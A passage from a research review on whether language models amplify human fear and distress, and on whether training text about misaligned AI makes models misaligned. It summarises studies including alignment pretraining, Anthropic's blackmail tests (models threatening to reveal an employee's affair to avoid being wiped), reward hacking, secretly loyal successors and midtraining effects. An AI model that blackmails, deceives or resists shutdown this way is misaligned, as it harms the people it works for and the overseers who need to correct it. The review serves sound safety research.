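GPT-3 looks like an amplifier, and its words included "boring", "tedious" and "frustrating". However, it gave only 30 different words, so its 15-point gap from the students could easily be chance. GPT-4's result is too large to dismiss as chance, though "anxiety" and "fearful" were still among its associations. The shares also count each word once, however often it came up, so they do not show whether the typical answer was fearful.

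Two later studies examined whether language models associate mathematics with anxiety as people do. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025) reported a link in students but not in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues, 2026) compared Italian students with students simulated by OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, each with their own age, sex, course and family background. It measured what share of the words linked to either "mathematics" or "anxiety" were linked to both. The share was 0.13 among psychology students with high mathematics anxiety, between 0.02 and 0.04 among students with low anxiety, and below 0.02 among the simulated students.

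The simulated psychology students associated mathematics with negative words, as the real ones did, but they did not link panic, exams and stress in the way anxious students do. Gariboldi and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the cultural attitude but misses the part learned from experience. But the prompts never told the model to play an anxious student, and the real psychology students gave far more varied answers than the simulated ones. A model that uses a narrower range of words will tend to miss rarer associations of every kind, including fearful ones.

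### News and fiction

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) comes closest to testing the mirror account. It compares ordinary news articles with text generated by base models. The researchers collected about 13,000 *New York Times* articles published after the six models they tested were released. They gave each model the headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph and let it write the rest. A separate program then labelled the main emotion in each human and generated paragraph.

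| Emotion | Human paragraphs | Six base models | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% | 0.77–0.86 |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% | 0.77–0.89 |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% | 0.76–0.96 |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% | 1.03–1.14 |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% | 1.03–1.18 |

All six models expressed less fear than the journalists, and none had gone through post-training. The comparison is well matched because each generated paragraph has a human counterpart with the same beginning. The models wrote sad paragraphs more often than the journalists did, so they were not simply more cheerful.

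The comparison probably lowers the models' figures, because the journalists knew the whole story while the models had only a headline. A reporter who knows that smoke filled a stairwell can write a frightening sentence about it, and a model that has to guess may write something vaguer. The comparison also covers only the *New York Times*, which is a small part of the text the models learned from. The largest LLaMA model came closest to the human rate of fear, which fits the mirror account if larger models are better predictors. But the three smaller LLaMA models had nearly equal rates, so this is not much of a trend.

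The difference is larger in fiction. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared plot summaries of 819 lesser-known films with summaries GPT-4 wrote from each film's title, setting and genre, with the names changed. People with a background in English or story analysis sorted a sample of the plots by how the hero's fortunes rose and fell. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories that fall, recover and fall again made up 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises to success were three times as common in GPT-4's plots as in the human ones.

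Later studies support this. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in generated science fiction had more positive relationships than those in human stories. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured tension by how often a model could guess a story's ending, and found less tension in stories by leading models than in any other collection it examined. Language models acting as judges still preferred the generated stories to professional fiction. Using one model to grade the fear in another model's writing therefore calls for caution, since the two may have similar preferences.

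A horror story can frighten readers and still end happily. Even so, a model that amplified human dread in general would be unlikely to avoid unhappy endings so consistently. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have pushed GPT-4 towards a positive tone. The base models in the news comparison had no such training, and they still shifted away from fear, but by much less.

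### How sampling changes the amount of fear

Always picking the most likely token can turn a 60% chance of fear into a certainty. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the more likely continuations, has a milder version of the same effect. For a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

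*q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)*

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the program squares each one. Suppose a model must choose between a fearful and a calm continuation of the neighbours message, and has correctly learned that 60% of the continuations on a certain forum are fearful. Squaring gives 0.36 for fear and 0.16 for calm, so fear's share rises to 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. In letters to the council, where 30% of continuations are fearful, the squares are 0.09 and 0.49, and fear's share falls to 16%.

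Lowering the temperature has made the forum posts more fearful and the letters calmer, although the model has learned nothing new about neighbours. It makes the majority response in each context more common. So one model can amplify fear where most people are afraid and reduce it where most are not, and an average over all contexts could hide both effects.

Some of the results above fit this explanation. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which raises a probability of 60% to 64% and lowers one of 30% to 23%. Fear appeared in a minority of the human news paragraphs and was rarer still in the models' paragraphs, while neutral paragraphs were a majority in the human text and more common in the models'. The ratio of male to female pronouns was 1.71 to 1 in the human text and about 1.9 to 1 in the LLaMA models' text. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 overused the most common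 human plot, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation. Joy and sadness were also minority emotions in the human news, but the models expressed both more often. Steady rises to success were rare in human film plots, but three times as common in GPT-4's. The size of temperature's effect is also hard to predict. If the program had made one choice per paragraph between fear and everything else, a temperature of 0.7 would have cut fear from 10.8% to about 5%, far below what the researchers observed. But programs actually apply temperature to each token, and a headline about a massacre largely determines the emotion before the model generates the first token.

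### When a machine's judgements return to people

A machine that learns from human judgements can also exaggerate their bias, and can then shift people's own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. The answers leaned slightly towards sad. A classifier trained on these answers leaned further towards sad than the people had. When new participants saw the classifier's answers, their own judgements also shifted towards sad, by more than when people interacted only with other people.

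A small bias can grow in this way because many classifiers report only the more likely label, which has the same effect as always picking the most likely token. If 53% of people call a certain ambiguous face sad, such a classifier will label it sad every time, and its output won't reflect the disagreement among the people who labeled its training data.

The classifier was not a language model, and the task concerned sadness in faces rather than fear in text. The experiment therefore shows that people can absorb an exaggerated bias from a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether chatbots exaggerate fear. The evidence from news and fiction suggests that a chatbot would often pass back less fear than it took in. Long conversations are a separate question, because there the model also responds to one user's growing alarm.

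### Training on generated text

Text from language models now appears on the web, and some of it ends up in the training text of later models. This could turn a small departure from human writing into a large one. Suppose each new model learns the proportions in its training text perfectly and everyone samples from it at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how the proportions of the two kinds of neighbours message from before change from model to model, first when all the training text comes from the previous model, and then when half is generated and half is fresh human writing.

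| Training text for each new model | Fearful share in human text | After one round | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| All generated | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Half generated, half human | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Half generated, half human | 30% | 23% | 19% | 18% | 17% |

Without human text, each context ends up entirely fearful or entirely calm. When half the text is human, the distortion grows for a few rounds and then stops, because the human half keeps moving the proportions back toward those in human writing. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much human writing developers keep, and real mixtures may not follow this example.

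Chance can remove fears too, even at a temperature of 1. If one passage in a thousand mentions a particular rare fear, a sample of a thousand generated passages has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the fear would have no examples of it to learn from, and neither would its successors. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues as evidence that training on generated text can harm a model's performance. But a model can perform worse without expressing more fear, and losing rare content would make later models' writing less varied without necessarily making it more fearful.

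People also choose which generated text to publish and share. Ghafouri and Ferrara point to earlier research in which emotional content had an advantage when people passed it on. Suppose 8% of a model's passages are fearful, against 10% of human ones, and people are three times as likely to post a fearful passage as a calm one. About 21% of the posted passages would then be fearful. A new model trained on those posts would learn from text with about twice the share of fearful passages found in human writing, even though the first model produced fearful passages less often than people do.

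## Do stories about dangerous AI make models behave like the AI in them?

Frightening stories about AI could lead a model to act out a human fear as well as repeat it, because a chatbot's software sets the model to write the part of an AI. If the AIs in its training text usually lie and resist being switched off, a model that predicts text well might write the part that way. Frightening stories about disease may lead a model to alarm its users, but it can't fall ill like the people in the stories.

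Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that text about misaligned AI makes models trained on it misaligned. An AI is misaligned if it works against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the hypothesis its best-known form in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the name TurnTrout (2025). He argued that a model that learns to predict blog posts about how powerful AI will probably have bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models, and then persuade an AI company to try the best ones on a large scale. He did not want people to stop writing about the danger, and doubted that self-censorship would matter among trillions of other tokens. Transformer's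 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the problem is still "pretty hypothetical".

It is hard to trace a model's behaviour to particular stories, as an exchange under Turner's post shows. Turner had cited an influence function, a method for estimating which training passages contributed most to a given output. When a model wrote that an AI would prefer to remain functional, the top result was a script about a disobedient computer named Hal 9000. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, noted that the second result had no AI in it and was a story about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. The model could have learned about wanting to survive from many human stories about death, so removing Hal from its training text might change very little.

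Another commenter doubted that any filter could keep a capable model ignorant of deception for long. Turner replied that the aim was not to keep models from knowing what deception is. He worried that repeated statements that AI deceives would make them more likely to deceive.

### Four versions of one model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. Each model was small compared with commercial chatbots, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

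The unfiltered model learned from 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the filtered model, a program removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds such as Hal, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to replace them. The bad-AI and good-AI models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, which other language models wrote as news articles, research papers, film plots and other kinds of text. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation took the misaligned action for the bad-AI model and the aligned action for the good-AI model.

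The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action was always tempting because it would, for example, help an AI keep running or gain resources. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

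| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus bad-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered plus good-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model provides the best evidence about text that people actually wrote. It made misaligned choices 14 points less often than the unfiltered model on one set of questions and 18 points less often on the other, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the unfiltered model more likely to choose badly. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral news and technical papers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from frightening stories. Tice and colleagues also point out that the filtered model probably knew little about AI in general. It had read about very few AIs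 with a reason to deceive anyone, so it may not have recognized what an AI could gain from the misaligned choices.

### What 45% means with two options

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, because the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore only slightly better than having no preference.

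The same score can describe very different models. Suppose a model guesses on a share *g* of the questions, and on the rest it goes by what the options say and picks the misaligned action in a share *m* of cases. Then:

*misaligned choices = g/2 + (1 − g) × m*

A model would score 45% if it never guessed and was misaligned on 45% of the questions, or if it guessed on 80% of them and was misaligned on a quarter of the rest.

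The low scores are more informative, since guessing alone contributes *g*/2. The good-AI model scored 9%, so it can have guessed on at most 18% of the questions, and the filtered model on at most 62%. The bad-AI model's 51% doesn't limit how much it guessed, because a model that ignored the options entirely would score about the same. The bad-AI documents seem to have removed a slight preference for behaving well without creating a clear preference for behaving badly. Even that may overstate their effect, because Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and some of the 6-point difference from the unfiltered model could be chance.

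The bad-AI model does not appear to have amplified its stories either. Each question they covered had an average of 2,780 bad-AI documents, probably more than people had written about that particular situation. The AI in these documents always took the misaligned action, but the model chose it 51% of the time, much less often than if it had mirrored them. The good-AI model came far closer to mirroring its documents. This comparison is rough, because a multiple-choice question is a different context from a film plot, and nobody counted how AIs behave in the rest of the training text.

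These percentages don't estimate how often a model would deceive a real user. The questions deliberately describe difficult situations, and picking option B is easier than carrying out a deception. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

### Why the bad-AI documents did so little

There were about as many good-AI documents as bad-AI documents, but the good ones moved the score by 36 points and the bad ones by 6. This may be because the ordinary text already contained many examples of misbehaving AIs, so adding more taught the model little. Detailed accounts of an AI that considers deceiving its developers and decides against it were probably much rarer.

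Timing also mattered. In further runs, Tice and colleagues added the extra documents only in the last 9% of base-model training, or only in a final stage that made up 1% of it. Both kinds of document then changed the base model's choices more than when they were spread across all of training, even though the late runs used only about a tenth as many tokens from them. A model may lose much of what it learned from an early story as it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens about other things. Ordinary science fiction is scattered throughout the training text, so it may affect a model less than documents added at the end.

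It is less clear why the effect of the bad-AI documents did not carry over to the held-out questions when the effect of the good-AI documents did. The researchers had tailored each document of both kinds to one question, so the model may have learned what an AI does in that situation without learning anything about AIs in general, but that alone would not explain the difference. Perhaps good conduct is easier to generalise, because being honest and accepting oversight look much alike from one situation to the next, while the way an AI would misbehave depends on what it could gain.

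The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, the bad-AI model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. The reversal did not happen in every run, and some ways of adding the bad-AI documents late left the model worse even after post-training.

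The good-AI documents still helped after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the good-AI model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. In another comparison after post-training, the rates of misaligned actions were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. Post-training slightly worsened the good-AI model, possibly because the safety examples used in it mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests from users and rarely covered AIs that deceive or seek power.

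### The blackmail tests

Anthropic came to the same question because models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests it published in 2025. In one version, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe. The reasoning that Anthropic quotes shows more calculation than fear (decommissioning would end the model's ability to pursue its goal), but an AI that threatens people to avoid being switched off is one of people's greatest fears about the technology.

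*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

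They now think the gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email. They argue that, with little guidance for that situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in such a story would be likely to behave.

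To test this, they changed the AI's name, and they report the result for a related scenario in which the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently linked good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. But misbehaviour was still quite common under that name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

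They also tried to change the prior. They took a base model, trained it further on new documents written by language models, and then taught it to chat with a generic set of conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well. A large, carefully made set of both kinds reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

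About 12,000 of the stories showed what the researchers call good "mental health". Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described what was going on in their minds. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the calm mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

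### Was science fiction to blame?

The fall from 65% to 19% shows that new text can change what a model does in a situation the text never mentions. It does not show that old fiction caused the blackmail, because the new text could have reduced blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they did not test this by training a model without science fiction. Tice and colleagues did remove writing about AI from a model's training text, but the model was much smaller and was tested on multiple-choice questions.

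Even if the model did fall back on its prior, it need not have learned that prior from stories about AI. People in novels and crime reports often use affairs as leverage, and a model could have learned the whole scheme from those texts. It could likewise have learned self-preservation from examples like the dying man and the snake.

The argument against the two rival explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that further training with rewards kept improving the models' behaviour, and took this as a sign that rewards had not caused the blackmail. But they ran that training on tasks they had picked to teach harmlessness. The result is reasonable evidence that Claude's harmlessness training did not cause the blackmail, but weak evidence about whether training in coding or other skills did.

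Another problem is that the 65% came from a model trained on no extra documents. Any long discussion of how an AI should behave might have helped, whether or not the AI in it behaved well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the missing comparison. The company took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

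On a version of the blackmail test, the good-AI copy behaved better than the bad-AI copy, so the content of the documents mattered. But the bad-AI copy behaved no worse than the copy without extra documents, which is evidence against the idea that stories about misbehaving AI teach models to misbehave. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make questions of good and bad conduct more salient to the model. If so, part of the benefit of Anthropic's documents may have come from their subject rather than the good example they set.

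Later Claude models did much better on the blackmail tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result comes from a particular set of tests and doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A model might also score well because it recognises the test. The researchers experimented on models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, but newer models may have learned from text about it.

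### Does later training matter more?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems come to pursue goals of their own. (The question about designing a successor is based on a passage from it.) Critics told the group that such writing could cause the behaviour it describes. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, seems to predate the 2026 experiments. It argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. As evidence, it offers that Claude does not act like the Terminator, although its training text contained plenty of killer robots, and that Claude shows an interest in animal rights, which is common at Anthropic but not among people on the internet or fictional robots. The group thinks unwanted habits, too, usually come from what post-training rewarded.

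Its main evidence is an Anthropic study by Hu and colleagues (2025), *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by rigging the test meant to check a program. As the AI Futures Project describes the study, one version of Claude was trained on invented documents stating that Claude cheats constantly, and another on documents stating that it never does. The first version cheated more when it had the chance. But cheating fell steeply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour and not just the format of its answers. In one condition the first version still cheated slightly more, and the group admits that the paper does not explain why.

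The AI Futures Project adds that the documents in that study were far more prominent than ordinary text, because the researchers trained the model on them in concentrated form after pretraining and the documents discussed Claude by name. Stories about other robots, scattered among trillions of tokens, should have less influence. The name test in *Teaching Claude Why* gives some support to the point about names, since what a model had learned about "Claude" did not fully carry over to an AI with a different name.

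Later experiments give this reply mixed support. Tice and colleagues spread their documents throughout pretraining, which answers part of the objection about concentrated doses, and the benefit of the good-AI documents survived post-training. The harm from the bad-AI documents, which worried the AI Futures Project's critics, did not survive it in the main experiment. But the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time after post-training, even when instructed to be harmless, so this post-training was hardly dominant. It was also light by commercial standards and included no training to solve problems by reasoning.

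OpenAI's experiment included that kind of training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies still ranked in the order that self-fulfilling misalignment predicts, but the gaps were smaller and behaviour was much better overall. In most of the chat tests, the good-AI and bad-AI copies behaved about equally well, and when the models carried out tasks by themselves, they did not differ significantly on average. So the effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document, and that more text, or text added earlier, might have had a stronger effect.

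Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through further training with rewards. The two companies' results may not conflict. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct and described a whole character, and its later training encouraged the same conduct. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios, and its later training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding.

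*Teaching Claude Why* also contains strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's side. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios like the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried chats in which *users* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. If a few million tokens of good post-training can nearly eliminate the behaviour on these tests, the pretraining prior is not hard to override once developers know where the gap in post-training is.

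The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Post-training seems to override the prior in situations it covers well, and the prior matters where its coverage is poor. The AI Futures Project's reply mostly concerns ordinary chats, which post-training covers best. The blackmail tests found a gap in coverage when a model acts by itself with tools, a setting that had only recently become common.

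The AI Futures Project expected post-training to matter even more in future because developers were using a growing share of their computing power for it, but admitted that the link between computing power and influence was only an intuition. An experiment from September 2026 suggests that the conclusion may be right even if the amount of training is a poor guide to its influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who assign trading crews to jobs. In the documents, the dispatchers follow a charter of fairness rules even when a cheaper crew is available.

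The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the fair and cheapest choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure dropped to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

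The 90% figure agrees with *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Earlier text can therefore determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples can override it. Baines and colleagues did not test stories about dangerous AI, and they note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, a motive that 2% of the examples can overturn does not seem deeply ingrained. That would be true of good motives learned from good stories as well as bad ones learned from science fiction.

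The AI Futures Project and Turner both think that developers should change what goes into training and that writers should keep writing stories about dangerous AI. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that developers don't need to find and remove every such story, because adding good examples worked better than filtering. Adding those examples did lower the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

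### Labels on bad behaviour

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use stories about bad AI to make a model better. If such stories worked simply by example, more of them should always make a model worse. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented word, and behave well everywhere else. In one document, an AI in this mode tells a man with jaw pain and a heavy left arm that he probably strained himself lifting weights. A note then explains that outside the mode the AI would tell him to call the emergency services.

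Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice when the prompt told it that it was in quarantine mode. Such training usually makes a model misbehave more widely. When they tested the model without the invented word, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning but not trained on the documents. The rates for other kinds of misbehaviour were 17% and 41%. The first model had learned from a very large number of stories about bad AI, but it behaved better because those stories tied the bad behaviour to particular circumstances.

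However, the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour. A simpler method, which openly asks for bad advice during fine-tuning, worked at least as well. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a model learns "AIs misbehave" from every story in which one does. Much science fiction also comes with a frame, such as a warning or a moral, and models may learn some of that too.

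### Learning from characters who are not AI

The examples of the dying man and the snake raised the possibility that a model learns how to behave from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested this by fine-tuning finished chatbots on short stories with only human characters. One experiment trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people who give helpful advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking advice suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper then gives friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice.

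Those 100 stories, or 1.7% of the total, changed the chatbot's behaviour. When a user insulted it partway through an ordinary conversation, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a version that had learned only from the harmless stories. It never did so with polite users. The test conversations covered subjects that were not in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. In the stories, the helper turned harmful every time someone insulted it, so the 16% rate isn't a sign of amplification, even though it is much higher than the share of stories that showed the behaviour.

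Attitudes also carried over when no character stated them. In another set of stories, a helper's body language hinted that it disliked working on spreadsheets, although it gave good advice about them. An open model called Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time before it learned from these stories, and 16% afterwards. After stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, the figure was 66%. Novels also convey fear through body language, such as trembling hands and glances at the door, so a model might pick up a fearful manner from them, but the study did not test that.

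When the training set mixed stories about helpful people who had one odd habit with stories about dismissive people who had another, the chatbot showed the helpful people's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive people's in about 10%. When a prompt told it to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive people's habit. It had evidently learned both habits and used the one that matched the character it was playing.

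This suggests a change to the original hypothesis. A model's tendency to copy a villain may depend less on whether the villain is a machine than on how closely it resembles a polite, helpful assistant. Hal, who is courteous and helps the crew for much of the film, should then be a worse influence than the Terminator, and so should a human adviser who is kind until someone insults him. These experiments used thousands of stories that repeated a single pattern, at the end of training, when such text has the most effect. A single novel seen midway through pretraining would have far less influence, regardless of what kind of villain it had.

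## Does training after pretraining calm a model or worsen its distress?

To learn whether a chatbot writes more despairing text than it learned from, researchers would ideally search its training text for people in the same situation, such as being told for the seventh time that their answer is wrong, and count how many write something like "I give up". For most chatbots, nobody outside the company can do this, because the training text is secret. The nearest substitute is the chatbot's base model, whose continuation of a conversation estimates how the training text would have continued. If the chatbot expresses more distress than its base model from the same starting point, post-training probably added the difference.

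A base model can underestimate how often people despair, which makes post-training look worse than it is. In the news comparison, the base models wrote fearful paragraphs less often than journalists did. Suppose 4% of people in the training text despaired at a certain point, but the base model wrote despairing text there only 2% of the time. An instruct model that did so 4% of the time would have an amplification ratio of 2 against its base model and 1 against the training text. The two models may also treat the same words differently, because the base model still has to infer from them who is writing.

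### Rejecting every answer

Soligo and colleagues made this comparison in March 2026, after measuring how much distress finished chatbots express. They gave nine models from seven families tasks such as reaching 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. They told the models that a solution existed, but there was none. Other tasks were simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, or requests from a collection of real chats. The conversations lasted three to eight turns, and the user rejected every answer.

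The researchers collected 4,000 responses per model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative line in each and scored it from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high frustration. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, came within one point of Claude's score on 78% of 260 sampled responses. The scale is still crude, since one reply that scored 0 included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

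More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached high frustration, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced harsh self-criticism, but its text stayed coherent. The behaviour is not unique to Google's models. In an earlier test with different puzzles, 20% of fifth replies from Microsoft's small Phi-4 model showed high frustration, compared with 34% of Gemma's. All these models date from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

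The study also tested for fear, which is quite different from frustration over a puzzle. A Claude model acted as an auditor and spent up to 20 turns trying to draw out a particular emotion. For fear, it could threaten the model being tested with shutdown or hint at terrible consequences. Of the open models tested, Gemma scored highest on fear, depression and frustration, but not on anger. The test used only about ten conversations per emotion for each model.

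Further experiments tested what caused the escalation. When the user said "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, Gemma's frustration on the impossible puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7, so being stuck was not enough to cause the escalation. When the researchers kept the rejections but replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted, about 14% of its replies to puzzles reached high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in ordinary conversations.

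That looks like the feedback in which each alarmed sentence makes the next more likely. But deleting the replies removed Gemma's failed sums as well as its emotional language, and a person might also be calmer without their own mistakes in front of them. A better test would delete only the emotional language and keep the sums.

### The same openings for base and instruct models

For the base-model comparison, the researchers took 20 highly frustrated replies by Gemma's instruct version, ten to puzzles and ten to word-based questions. They cut each reply off where the emotional language began. They also made a second version of each puzzle reply, cut off after 20 tokens, while the tone was still calm. They then had Claude reword the openings so that Gemma's style would not favour Gemma. The base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

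The base models behaved much alike on the puzzles, where none averaged more than 1.5 on the frustration scale. They differed somewhat more on the questions in words, where 14% of continuations by OLMo's base model showed high frustration, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. With the calm openings, Gemma's instruct version reached high frustration 6% of the time and its base model 2%, as mentioned earlier, while the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

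The gap between 6% and 2% is less reliable than it looks. Each model wrote 50 continuations for each of ten calm openings, or 500 in total, so the percentages represent about 30 frustrated continuations and about 10. Most of the 30 could have come from one or two openings. The researchers also chose openings from replies in which Gemma's instruct version had gone on to despair, which biased the test towards finding despair in that version. They reworded only the last reply in each conversation, so Gemma's instruct version was continuing a conversation otherwise in its own words. Using openings from all three model families would have been fairer.

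None of this explains why post-training lowered distress in Qwen and OLMo, since both versions of each were continuing another model's conversation. The evidence for this calming effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that post-training raised distress in Gemma. The rise in Gemma is also plausible, given how much Gemma differed from the other families in the full conversations, but the shared openings are a poor measure of how large it is, because they involved no further rejections and most of Gemma's distress built up over several turns.

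Post-training can therefore raise or lower a model's distress, depending on what it contains. Soligo and colleagues did not have the details of Gemma's post-training, so they could not say which part was responsible for its effect. Candidates include training on user approval and training on example conversations for the model to copy. The researchers suggest studying OLMo to find out what makes a model calmer, because its developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions.

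### Repairing Gemma

When the prompt told Gemma that it was naturally calm and the user added encouragement to each rejection, its average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still reached high frustration. The researchers next fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm replies, which did not help. Fine-tuning on a second set, written in the voice of a cheerful teacher, slightly increased its distress and more than doubled the length of its replies. The researchers suspect that the extra words left more room for emotion.

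They then tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. If *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and *π₀* is the probability that the original model gave to it, the loss for one pair is:

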